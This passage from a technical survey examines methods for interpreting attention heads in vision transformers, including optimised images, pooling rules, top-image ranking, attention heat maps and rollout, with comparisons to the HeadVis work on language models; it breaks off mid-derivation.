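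For one neuron in layer 5, the optimised image looked like gravel. The matching photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron was active on the pebbles but not the lizard. In layer 10 of a CLIP model, another optimised image resembled skulls and tombstones. The photographs for that neuron included bloody weapons and zombies, which look quite different but share a theme.

The photographs sometimes showed that the optimised image was misleading. One CLIP feature produced an image of a crowd of people, but its top photographs suggested that it responded to the repetition of any object. Someone who saw only the optimised image would probably have called the feature a crowd detector.

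The same procedure failed for queries, keys and values. High-frequency patterns dominated the images, and those for early layers looked no different from those for deep layers. The 768 query coordinates in a layer come from 12 heads with 64 coordinates each, so each image was optimised to excite a single coordinate inside one head. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a score for a whole head.

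Ghiasi and colleagues got less uniform results for the inputs to the attention layers, which also have 768 coordinates per token. The images were roughly meaningful in early layers and more confused in deeper ones. They warn that images for the same coordinate in different layers can look alike because the residual stream carries its value forward, so a resemblance doesn't mean that both layers computed the feature. The researchers judged the contrast between neurons and attention vectors by eye, from example images.

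### One patch or every patch

Summing over patches hides where a feature gets its information. *Transformer and Mixer Features*, an informal web article by blbadger, compares images optimised to excite a neuron at one patch with images optimised to excite neurons at all patches. Most of these images are optimised for the output of the feed-forward layer, and none for a single head.

The article defines its loss as the distance between the activations $z_p$ and a large constant $C$. This looks different from the sum that Ghiasi and colleagues used, but while every activation is below $C$,

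$$\nabla_x \sum_p |C - z_p(x)| = -\sum_p \nabla_x z_p(x),$$

so descending the loss raises the sum of the activations. The two methods differ only once an activation passes $C$, when the gradient starts to push it back down. After each step, the program blurs the image slightly and shifts it at random.

In a ViT with 32-pixel patches, a neuron at one patch generally produced a pattern in that patch's part of the image. blbadger ran the same test on MLP-Mixer, a network that mixes patches with a feed-forward layer instead of attention. In MLP-Mixer, a neuron at one patch often responded to the whole image, or to a region away from its own patch, even by the fourth block. When the target covered all patches, the two networks looked much more alike. The all-patch images showed what the neurons responded to, but little of the difference in where the information came from.

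Ottlik saw something similar in DeiT-S/16, a small ViT with a different training procedure. For a first-layer neuron at the top left patch, the optimised image had a small ball of colour or texture in that corner and a general texture elsewhere. Targeting the same neuron at other patches moved the ball across the image. Images optimised for neurons at the CLS token, which has no position in the image, had textures and neon patterns but no ball.

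Ottlik found that optimising over all patches often, but not always, summarised a neuron well. He also fed altered images to one neuron to see which part of its optimised image mattered. Blue seemed to matter more than the brownish-yellow pattern in the background. He describes these tests as naive, but the idea is useful because an optimised image can contain features that contribute little to the score, and editing the image is an easy way to find them.

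The choice between one patch and all patches should matter even more for a head, because heads move information between patches. Suppose a head copies texture from the patch directly above each query. Maximising its output at one patch should produce the texture one patch higher, which reveals the direction of the transfer. Maximising the sum over all patches would tend to fill the image with the texture and hide the offset.

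The choice matters much less at the end of the network. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the CLS classifier lost only about eight percentage points of accuracy, on average, when they applied it to a single last-layer patch instead of the CLS token. Top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five highest-ranked, fell from 97.16% to 90.99%. A last-layer feature for shopping carts was also active fairly evenly across the image, whereas the gravel neuron in layer 5 was active only at the gravel.

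They concluded that the last layer behaves much like average pooling with learned weights. If a feature has the same value $s$ at all $N$ tokens, the mean, maximum and CLS value all equal $s$. Log-sum-exp gives $s + \log N$, which differs only by a constant. All four scores would then rank photographs identically and give the optimiser the same gradient.

The drop in accuracy shows that the tokens are not fully interchangeable. Accuracy is also a coarse test, since two tokens can lead to the same class while differing in many features. For a head in the last layer, similar outputs across tokens would make the choice of query matter less. The head would still pool over source tokens through its attention weights, and its optimised image would depend on those weights. In earlier layers, where activation maps stay local, mean and maximum pooling can produce quite different images.

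### Optimising a query and a key together

Ottlik studies attention heads more directly. He looks for an image that makes a head attend strongly from a chosen query patch $i$ to a chosen key patch $j$, using the single attention logit $\ell_{ij}$ as his target. He chose the logit because its meaning, unlike that of a single query or key coordinate, doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

The images were strange, and Ottlik found it hard to tell which parts came from the query and which from the key. The gradient suggests why:

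$$\frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial q_i} = \frac{k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{ij}}{\partial k_j} = \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{64}} .$$

The query and key both start from noise, and the optimiser pushes each towards the current value of the other, so the final pair may be one of many that would match equally well. If a head matches ears with tails and also wheels with roads, the starting noise could decide which pair appears.

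A high logit also doesn't guarantee that the head attends to the chosen patch. In the early layers of DeiT-S/16, the CLS token received a large weight by default, and some heads attended only to it on most inputs. After Ottlik optimised the logit for a distant key, that logit was often still no higher than the logit for the CLS token or a nearby patch. If the optimised logit is 6 and the CLS logit is 8, the patch gets at most 12% of the attention.

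Maximising the difference between the two logits would address this directly:

$$\ell_{ij} - \ell_{i,\text{CLS}} = \log\frac{A_{ij}}{A_{i,\text{CLS}}} .$$

Shifting every key equally doesn't change this score, so the optimiser can't raise the score that way. Other patches could still draw attention away from patch $j$, which the logarithm of the attention weight would account for.

Ottlik also compared cases in which the query and key were the same patch with cases in which they were different. In the layer 2 heads that he shows, one pattern appeared fairly consistently when the two patches were the same or close together, and another when they were apart. Some of this may reflect the choice of target. Leaving biases aside, the logit of a token $x_i$ with itself is

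$$\ell_{ii} = \frac{x_i W_{QK} x_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{x_i\,(W_{QK} + W_{QK}^{\top})\,x_i^{\top}}{2\sqrt{64}} .$$

Only the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$ affects this score, so it cannot show any difference between "A attends to B" and "B attends to A". An extreme example, without the scaling factor, is

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A query from the token (1, 0) to the token (0, 1) has a logit of 1, and the reverse query has a logit of −1. Every token has a logit of 0 with itself, so an image optimised with the query and key at the same patch could reveal nothing about this head, even though the head attends more strongly in one direction than the other.

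The slides also include a version labelled "cross patch optim", which appears to optimise all patches at once, pairing each query with the key at the same patch. For one head in layer 1, this gave the same pattern as optimising a single patch, but for another head in that layer it did not, and Ottlik warns against always trusting the all-patch version. If the score is the sum of $\ell_{ii}$ over patches, it includes only the diagonal of the attention table and leaves out every transfer between different patches.

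His proposed next step was to fix a query patch and optimise the key. One way would be to store a query vector from a real photograph, then optimise a new image until one of its keys matches. The result would depend on the photograph, but it would separate the query's effect from the key's. Fixing the key and optimising the query instead would show which queries match a given key.

*Head-Hunter* (zer0int, 2025) provides code that uses gradient ascent to find, rank and visualise attention heads in CLIP models. The repository's short description refers to "Attention Head Max Visualization" but does not define the score or how the program pools it. Without these details, we can't tell whether an image reflects where a head attends, what it outputs or one of its internal coordinates. The ranking also depends on the score, because attention weights never exceed 1, while output norms have no fixed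 upper limit and can favour heads with large parameters.

Head-Hunter and Ottlik's slides are exploratory work by individuals, and are better sources of methods to try than of findings about heads. Head-Hunter's repository had one star and no forks when a software index recorded it shortly after its creation in August 2025. Ottlik lists more quantitative evaluation among his next steps.

### Why the attention vectors produced noise

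Ghiasi and colleagues' explanation is that a ViT packs too many concepts into the 768 coordinates of the queries, keys and values, so each coordinate helps represent several unrelated concepts. The feed-forward layer has four times as many coordinates, so it can represent concepts separately. Deeper attention inputs produce poorer images, which fits this explanation because deeper layers probably represent more concepts.

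But the feed-forward layer also differs in other ways, and width alone doesn't account for the results. One of the 38 models was a tiny DeiT whose feed-forward layer has only 768 neurons, as many as ViT-B/16 has query coordinates. Ghiasi and colleagues include its images in their evidence that the method works. A smaller model may represent fewer concepts, though, so it could be less crowded at the same width.

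blbadger also reports recognisable patterns from the outputs of ViT blocks, which become more abstract with depth. In the ViT-Base model these outputs have 768 coordinates per token. This sits awkwardly with the crowding explanation, although neither source measured how interpretable the images were.

A strong rival explanation for the confusing images is that the axes inside a head are arbitrary, unlike those of feed-forward neurons. A single query, key or value coordinate could therefore produce a confusing image even if the head had one simple function. Ottlik concludes that only features with a privileged basis, meaning axes that the computation singles out, are worth visualising.

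Research on language models gives this view some indirect support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations into more interpretable parts. If the original neurons are equally sparse, their axes are probably meaningful. The result doesn't show that the axes inside an attention head are meaningless, because it concerns only feed-forward neurons.

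Arbitrary coordinates also can't fully explain why these images are hard to read. The logit doesn't depend on the choice of axes, yet Ottlik's images for logits were hard to read. The axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary too, so we would expect unreadable images at every depth, but Ghiasi and colleagues found some meaningful images for attention inputs in early layers. Training may favour certain axes even when the algebra doesn't require it.

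Unsuitable pooling could also explain the noise. Summing over patches makes sense for a feed-forward neuron, because the layer multiplies the neuron's activation by the same output weights at every token. The sum therefore measures the neuron's total contribution across the patches. A head gives its values unequal weights, as this invented example for one value coordinate and three patches shows:

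| Image | Values at the patches | Average attention received | Plain sum | Attention-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 5 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 5 | 0.10 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 2 | 0.98 |

The plain sum is higher for image A, although the head passes on almost ten times as much in image B. An optimiser maximising the plain sum could therefore raise it through patches that the head doesn't attend to. Summing queries has a different problem. A query affects the output only through its match with particular keys, and the sum contains no information about those keys.

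Researchers could separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could randomly rotate the 3,072 feed-forward activations before choosing a target, which would keep the width and the pooling but destroy the natural axes. If the images turned to noise, arbitrary coordinates would be enough to explain the original failure. To test the pooling, they could replace the plain sum of value coordinates with the attention-weighted sum. They could then target a singular vector of the OV part, which doesn't depend on the head's internal axes, to see whether removing both problems gives clear images. If these images were still noisy in deep layers, crowding would become more plausible.

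A test of pooling rules for heads could follow the same plan. It would use one head, one output direction, and the same starting noise and image constraints throughout, optimising a separate image for each of the mean, the maximum, log-sum-exp and the CLS output. Scoring each image under all four rules would show whether the rules disagree or only produce different-looking images with similar scores.

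### Polysemantic neurons reconsidered

The crowding explanation draws on superposition, the wider belief that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. In October 2026, Cammarata challenged this belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped to establish the idea.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. In 2020 he and his co-authors described it as mixing cat faces with the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face and an angled car share. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A later revision of the essay clarified that the neuron still detects cats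 and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with the same model size and training data, but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn. The original network had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. In the improved version, he judges 99–100% of them easily interpretable. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the smaller ones used coarser concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network might have a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one would have several.

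If this holds for ViTs, crowding would be a weaker explanation for the noisy images, because a narrow layer would produce broad concepts instead of jumbled ones. Cammarata attributes the apparent disorder in InceptionV1 partly to poor learning and partly to weak interpretability tools. Optimising images for an unsuitable target score would be a similar problem with the tools.

However, his main figures are for neurons, and a head has neither a single activation at each token nor fixed internal axes. Finding that most neurons have one main function would not show that most heads do.

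Critics dispute how far the evidence goes even for neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also worries researchers may explain part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that the explanation is complete.

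An optimised image also shows one way to raise a score and may miss others. A broad enough description can fit almost any set of images, so a good one should also predict which images will fail to activate the neuron. The response to round shapes is useful evidence because round shapes were not among the examples that suggested the V shape.

Cammarata's language-model figures have drawn similar objections. His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open model, estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. thezvi, whose newsletter surveyed the reactions, considers the work a solid contribution but points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata says his percentage depends on his threshold for weak activations and on what he counts as one thing.

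Cammarata has also changed his view of what an explanation should describe. Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional quotes him as thinking of neurons less as nouns and "more as control flow", with each neuron determining what passes through part of the network. This view also suits attention heads, which route information between tokens. An image of only an object can't show that routing unless the target score includes the source and destination.

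### Making the images look natural

Newer methods address the noise by placing stronger constraints on the image. In 2023, Fel, Boissin, Boutin and colleagues introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*. They describe the image by its spatial frequencies, each of which has a magnitude, or strength, and a phase that determines where its peaks fall:

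$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(r\, e^{\mathrm{i}\varphi}\bigr).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the frequencies back into an image. MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$, so the optimiser can rearrange the image but can't add more fine detail than an average photograph contains. This rules out much of the usual high-frequency noise.

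VITAL (Gorgun, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to align its features inside the network with the statistics of features from real images, taking into account which features are relevant to the target. This constrains the image more specifically than a typical frequency spectrum does, but the result depends partly on which real images are used as the reference.

Either constraint could in principle be used with a target score for an attention head, but neither would fix a poorly chosen one. An image optimised for the mean logit could have a natural spectrum and still show a shift in the keys that leaves attention unchanged. Stronger constraints could even make this error harder to notice, because a plausible photograph looks more like an explanation than noise does.

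## Real images that excite a head

Searching real photographs avoids the noise of optimised images, but the result depends just as much on the target score. If the top-ranked photograph shows a dog on grass, the head may have moved information from the ear to the tail, or from the grass to the CLS token. The display therefore also has to mark a query patch and a key patch.

The marked pair should match the score. For a score based on attention weights, the matching pair has the largest $A_{ij}$. For a score based on the head output, a better choice is the pair with the largest $A_{ij}\lVert v_jW_O\rVert$, which is the length of the vector that token $j$ adds at token $i$. Luger and colleagues select pairs by this measure in language models.

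To save space, the search can discard each attention table once it has recorded the score and the two positions. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) needed 11 to 178 GB to keep the tables, depending on the number of heads in the model.

### Three scores, three winners

In this invented example, a dataset has three images with three patches each, and the head writes along a single direction, so each patch's value is one number.

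| Image | Attention weights | Values | Largest weight | Most attention received | Mean output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each patch gives itself 0.9 and the others 0.05 | 1, 1, 1 | **0.90** | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| B | Every patch gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.2 |
| C | Every patch gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5, 5, 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | **5.0** |

"Most attention received" is the highest average that any one patch receives over all queries.

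Each score ranks a different image first. The largest weight is in A, where the patches mostly attend to themselves. Ranking by received attention puts B first and marks patch 3, although that patch adds nothing to the head's output. Ranking by output size puts C first, which has the most diffuse attention. Its three patches contribute 2, 1.5 and 1.5 at every query, so marking only the strongest pair would make the head look more selective than it is.

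Ranking by received attention has a further problem in newer models such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. Some versions include registers, extra tokens that, like the CLS token, have no place in the image. In the last layer of a base-size DINOv2 with four registers, the CLS token gives them 25.6% of its attention, with 23.5% going to a single register, according to *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026). In DINOv3 the total is 30.6%. A search for the key that receives the most attention could easily pick a register, leaving no patch to mark. Excluding these tokens and rescaling the rest avoids this, but then an image whose patches receive 10% of the attention looks the same as one whose patches receive 90%.

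### Heads that follow position

Ranking images by attention is useful only if a head's attention varies with image content, and the attention of many early heads barely varies. Li and colleagues showed this by sorting the attention patterns of all 144 heads in a ViT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They first tried t-SNE, which plots similar items close together in two dimensions, but the raw patterns didn't separate clearly. They then set the largest 1% of weights in each pattern to 1 and the rest to 0, and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The compressed patterns formed clear clusters.

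An isolated cluster often held a single head's patterns from many different images. Li and colleagues counted 13 patterns between patches, built from four basic shapes in the attention table:

- A diagonal means that each patch attends to itself or to a patch at a fixed offset.
- A horizontal band means that a patch attends to several others in its row of the image.
- A vertical line means that many patches attend to the same one, such as a cat's face.
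- A block means that the patches in one region attend to each other.

Diagonals and horizontal bands mostly appeared in lower layers, whatever the image showed. Vertical lines and blocks depended on the content and appeared more often in higher layers. Four heads in one early layer, and four in the next, made each patch attend to its neighbour on the right, below, on the left or above. Patches at the edge of the image that had no such neighbour attended to the CLS token instead. The top-ranked photographs for such a head would reflect small fluctuations in its weights, but a viewer might still find a theme in the photographs.

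The 1% cutoff discards attention strength. Some heads placed near a strongly self-attending head in the layout attended to themselves only weakly, and less consistently across images.

To describe how far a head attends, Li and colleagues averaged its attention weights separately for patches zero steps away, one step away and so on. This profile retains detail that a single average distance loses. For example, a head that splits its attention between its own patch and distant ones can have the same average distance as one that attends only to patches halfway between. Lower layers had both heads that concentrated on one distance and heads that attended everywhere, while higher layers had only the second kind.

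Averaging attention maps over many images shows what a positional head does better than picking out single photographs. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) collected the attention maps of all patches over 5,000 images, shifted each map to put the attending patch in the centre, and averaged them. For a head that always attends one patch to the left, the average has a bright spot just left of centre, which would be a blur without the shift.

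These averages revealed heads that attend almost entirely to their own patch, heads that attend to a soft neighbourhood around it, and heads that attend along a row or column. Others attend to a spot at a fixed offset from the patch, and Walmer and colleagues found such heads under all six training methods they compared. They argue that a ViT needs these offset heads to tell whether one feature is above or beside another, because a symmetrical neighbourhood can't show direction. This is plausible, since every model had offset heads, but it doesn't prove that a ViT needs them.

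The training method mattered more in later layers. In DINO and MoCo, which learn to match altered views of the same photograph, the average attention from the CLS token formed a blob in the centre, where photographers tend to place their subject. In CLIP and a model trained on labels, it formed sparse spots that recurred across heads and layers and had no apparent spatial meaning. These spots remained after averaging over 5,000 images, so they must recur at the same positions, and a search by largest weight in these layers might mark the same few patches in many photographs.

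Joseph named three more geometric types of head in the first layer of a ViT: a corner head, an edges head and a modulus head. She named them after patterns she saw in the attention logits and presented them as preliminary results. Her project also offers a browser of top-activating images, but it covers the neurons of a small CLIP model, not heads.

### Colour, stripes and a shared map

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots a head's queries and keys from several images as points in one diagram. Each patch appears twice, once as a query and once as a key. If the plot works well, a query lies close to the keys it attends to, and patches from different photographs form clusters that show what the head has matched.

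Queries and keys often form separate clouds, so Yeh and colleagues adjust them in two ways that don't change attention. They add the same vector to every key so that the two clouds share a centre. This kind of shift is also what makes the mean logit unreliable as a score. They then multiply all queries by a constant and divide all keys by it, choosing the constant so that small distances correspond as closely as possible to large dot products. On a set of photographs, the rank correlation between distance and dot product averaged −0.873 for a ViT with 32-pixel patches and −0.884 for one with 16-pixel patches, where −1 would be a perfect match. Reducing the 64 dimensions to two or three adds further distortion, and one expert who tried the tool asked how to know whether the shapes could be trusted.

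Yeh and colleagues found the most striking heads with synthetic images. When they gave the 32-pixel ViT gradients of colour and brightness in every orientation, one head arranged the colourful patches by hue and another arranged the black-and-white patches by brightness. Similar patches clustered together wherever they were in the image, so position is an unlikely explanation. Given images of wave patterns, a third head arranged patches by the frequency and angle of the stripes. In heat maps for single images, patches attended most to others with the same colour, brightness or angle.

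In the early layers, the same ViT had heads in which each patch attended to its neighbour on one side, similar to those Li and colleagues found. Slightly later heads attended along whole rows or columns. In one head, each patch attended only to itself. That head's query and key weights had a correlation of 0.94, so its queries and keys were almost the same projection of each patch.

The synthetic images were good for finding these heads but can't show what the heads do on ordinary photographs. A gradient contains little except colour, so it can't reveal whether a head also matches fur or faces. The tool displayed only ten images per head for the larger patches and four for the smaller ones. It also left out the values, so it could not show what the heads pass on. A vision scientist whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed proposed testing whether identical stripes get different attention on a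 zebra and on an umbrella, which would show how much the surroundings matter.

### Ranking images by a head's importance

A head can be very active on an image without affecting the model's prediction. Li and colleagues therefore removed one head at a time, by setting its attention table to zero, and measured the effect with four scores. Two measure the change in the model's prediction, one for the correct class alone and one for the full set of class probabilities. The other two measure how much the output of the head's own layer changes, one at the CLS token and one at the patches.

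The scores sometimes disagreed. For example, removing a head that made each patch attend to the one above it changed the layer's output considerably but hardly affected the prediction. A head in the next layer had the same attention pattern and may have compensated for the removal.

Each image then has 144 importance scores, one per head, and Li and colleagues used them to place images with similar scores close together. The scores give another way to retrieve photographs for a head, by choosing those whose prediction depends on it. In a photograph of a macaw, one important last-layer head made the CLS token attend to the bird's blue wings. In a photograph of a woman's overskirt, another last-layer head attended to a fence in the background, and removing that head raised the probability of the correct class. Images like this are especially informative because they show where a head's contribution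 is harmful.

Removing heads one at a time misses any head that matters only when another is absent. One expert initially thought only the three heads that stood out for the macaw mattered, then pointed out that this was misleading.

### Position and content in newer models

Later studies of DINOv2, DINOv3 and SigLIP (which, like CLIP, is trained on images and captions) show that a marked pair of patches can easily mislead. Suppose the top photograph for a head marks a zebra's leg as the query and its neck as the key. The head may be matching parts of zebras, the positions of the two patches, or a part with a position.

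*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates these possibilities by splitting each token's vector into three parts: the average over all images and positions, the typical deviation from that average at the token's position, and the remainder, which is the content of the particular image. In a DINOv2 model and a ViT trained on labels, heads differed in whether they mainly matched content with content, content with position, or position with position. Most of the total interaction in both models involved content, and DINOv2 relied more than the label-trained model on combinations of content and position.

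*Objects as Addresses* (2026) tests whether heads in eight ViTs can distinguish two objects of the same category. It compares pairs of patches on the same object with pairs on different objects, matched for distance and direction. The matching is essential because, without it, closeness alone ranks a same-object pair above a different-object pair 79% of the time, against 50% by chance.

With the matching, the best heads still separated objects by where their patches attended. The table gives the same measure on held-out photographs for attention weights, value similarity and token similarity.

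| Model | Attention | Values | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 79.5% | 63.6% | 56.3% |
| DINOv3 | 81.0% | 59.6% | 60.5% |
| CLIP | 77.9% | 64.8% | 62.7% |
| SigLIP | 73.7% | 58.1% | 55.0% |

In a few heads in most of the models, patches on the same object tended to attend to a common region, which the study calls their address, even when the patches looked quite different. Identical copies of a zebra pasted into one scene had separate addresses, and moving a zebra moved its address. In a DINOv2 head, replacing the part of a query that specifies a region shifted the query's attention from one person to another, while random changes of the same size mostly left it in place.

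The usual display could hide the main function of these heads. A viewer who saw ten zebras with a leg and a neck marked would probably conclude that the head links legs to necks. Arrows drawn from every patch to its average destination would form two groups, one for each zebra. The average can also mislead, because the average destination of a patch that attends to two distant regions lies somewhere between them.

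Heads in the same layer can share a function or have different ones. *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) rejects four of the 12 heads in DINOv3's last layer as object detectors because, in its example, two miss parts of a man and two include much of the background. By contrast, *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) reports that all the heads of a DINOv2 attended at least partly to the box in a photograph of donuts in front of a box. A simple way to check for overlap is to compare the top images of several heads, since anything that appears in every list is not specific to one head.

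### HeadVis and heads in language models

The most detailed study of what top examples reveal about a head used text. Luger and colleagues at Anthropic applied their tool, HeadVis, to the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. They say heads are harder to visualise than neurons because a head's output can point in many directions, its QK and OV parts do different jobs, and its activity spreads over pairs of tokens throughout the text.

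HeadVis first colours each token in the text by the largest attention weight it gives to any other token. This pooling hides where the attention goes, but hovering over a token shows it. Pressing a key switches the colours to the largest weight each token receives. In a poem, "gleam" was strongly coloured, and hovering over it showed attention to the line break after "dream".

That head was an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Here it matched the "ee" sound instead of the exact word. Luger and colleagues established this by breaking the logit down into contributions from pairs of interpretable features, one at the query and one at the key. Only the QK part matched more loosely than in an ordinary induction head. Once the head had found the rhyme, its OV part copied the line break in the usual way.

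An early-layer head was polysemantic. Previous work had found that it measured the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Its top examples showed two further behaviours:

- The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second to the first.
- It did the same for long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

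For the token pairs with the largest outputs, Luger and colleagues plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions of variation. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each plot. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention.

The head's function was still narrower than the top examples suggested. When Luger and colleagues changed only the year in a sentence, the head attended strongly for years from 1000 to 1986 but not beyond. The feature analysis had not revealed this limit either.

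Researchers knew one middle-layer head as the head that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question, but none of its top examples contained such a question. The plots showed a continuous cloud without clusters. Across sentiment labels, dialogues and multiple-choice questions, the head seemed to find content that the model had already marked as relevant and copy it. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is one broad function, but they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example.

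Another middle-layer head attended between places, people and teams, but its top examples didn't show why. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues suspected that it attended to the item that didn't belong, so they wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were in a named country when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

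The head's weights supported this rule. With averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's projections reverse the sign. But many of the head's real examples didn't fit the rule, and Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of its function.

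### What the top examples hide

The top-scoring images can leave out a common but weaker behaviour. Imagine a vision head that scores between 8 and 10 on 1,000 photographs of stripes and between 5 and 7 on 5,000 photographs of wheels. The 20 top-scoring images would all show stripes, although the head responds to wheels five times as often. Sampling images from several score ranges would reveal the wheels. Clustering the head's output vectors could then separate the two functions, if their outputs point in different directions. Clustering can't separate the functions of a single neuron, because its output always lies along one direction, and later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart.

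A head may also attend to a patch or word because of information that isn't visible there. In one text about Zambia, the odd-one-out head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently meaningless "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied Zambian features to the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries they tried, the median weight was 0.27.

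Top examples can also hide a head's priorities. A head may attend to a face if there is one and to a hand otherwise, because faces get higher logits. Any image with both would make it look like a face head. Luger and colleagues note that they have so far studied only single pairs of tokens, which can't reveal this kind of competition.

Several of these lessons should carry over to vision, because they follow from the structure of attention, which ViTs share. For instance, a marked patch of plain sky may hold features of the bird beside it. Tracing those features to their source may be harder than in text, because they can come from any patch in the image rather than only from earlier tokens.

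If most patches attend to a register or another attention sink, colouring patches by maximum attention would mainly show how strongly each patch attends to that sink. A ViT version of the display would have to remove such tokens or show them separately.

HeadVis provides no evidence about how many vision heads are polysemantic, or whether their functions would form clusters as clean as those of the line-width head. The year test could be adapted to images by varying the hue or angle of a pattern in small steps and recording where the head stops responding. Yeh and colleagues' gradients already contain suitable images, though they used them to find heads rather than to look for such limits. An odd-one-out test would be harder to build, because replacing one animal with another in a photograph also changes the outline, the colours and the edges with the background, whereas replacing one city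 with another in text changes only a word or two. It would need the same kind of matching that *Objects as Addresses* uses for distance and direction.

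## Attention heat maps and the averaging behind them

A heat map colours each patch according to the attention it receives, showing many entries of the attention table at once, whereas a marked pair of patches shows only one. ViT-B/16 has 144 heads and 197 possible queries, so it produces 28,368 such maps for one photograph. A figure usually shows just one map, either selected from these or averaged over some of them.

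### From attention weights to an overlay

Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *A²*, follow a common recipe. They take the last layer, use the CLS token as the query, average the weights over all heads, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Every step in such a recipe discards something:

| Step | Common choice | What the map leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The last | Transfers between patches in earlier layers |
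| Query | The CLS token | Where the patches themselves attend |
| Head | The mean over all heads | Which head attended where |
| Tokens outside the image | Drop them and rescale the rest | How much attention the patches received in total |
| Enlargement | Blend between neighbouring patches | The coarseness of the original grid |
| Colour | Stretch from the smallest weight to the largest | The actual size of the weights |

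The choice of query depends on what the map is for. The CLS row shows which patches contribute to the image summary, and a patch's row shows where that patch gets its information. Averaging all the rows shows how much attention each patch receives overall, but it can hide a head's attention pattern, even a very regular one. For example, if every patch attends only to its left neighbour, the map for a single query has one bright spot, but the average over queries is almost flat because nearly every patch receives attention from exactly one other.

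The last two steps can make a map look more informative than it is. In ViT-B/16, each weight covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, so any finer detail, such as an outline that closely follows a dog's ear, comes from the blending. Stretching the colours can also make a map with weights between 0.005 and 0.006 look as vivid as one with weights between 0 and 0.6. Printing the largest weight beside the map would show the difference.

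### Attention rollout

A bright patch in a last-layer map may owe its brightness to something elsewhere in the image. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to trace attention back through all the layers to the original patches. Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Average the attention tables of all heads in layer $l$ to get $\bar A^{\,l}$.
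2. Add the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection, and divide each row by its sum.
3. Multiply the resulting tables across the layers.

Each row of $\bar A^{\,l} + I$ sums to 2, so for $L$ layers this gives

$$T^{\,l} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\bar A^{\,l} + I\bigr), \qquad R = T^{L}\,T^{L-1}\cdots T^{1}.$$

The CLS row of $R$, without its first entry, becomes the heat map.

Take an invented network with two layers and two tokens, the CLS token and one patch. In layer 1, both tokens attend only to the CLS token. In layer 2, both attend only to the patch. With rows for the receiving token and the CLS token first,

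$$\bar A^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar A^{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the identity and halving gives

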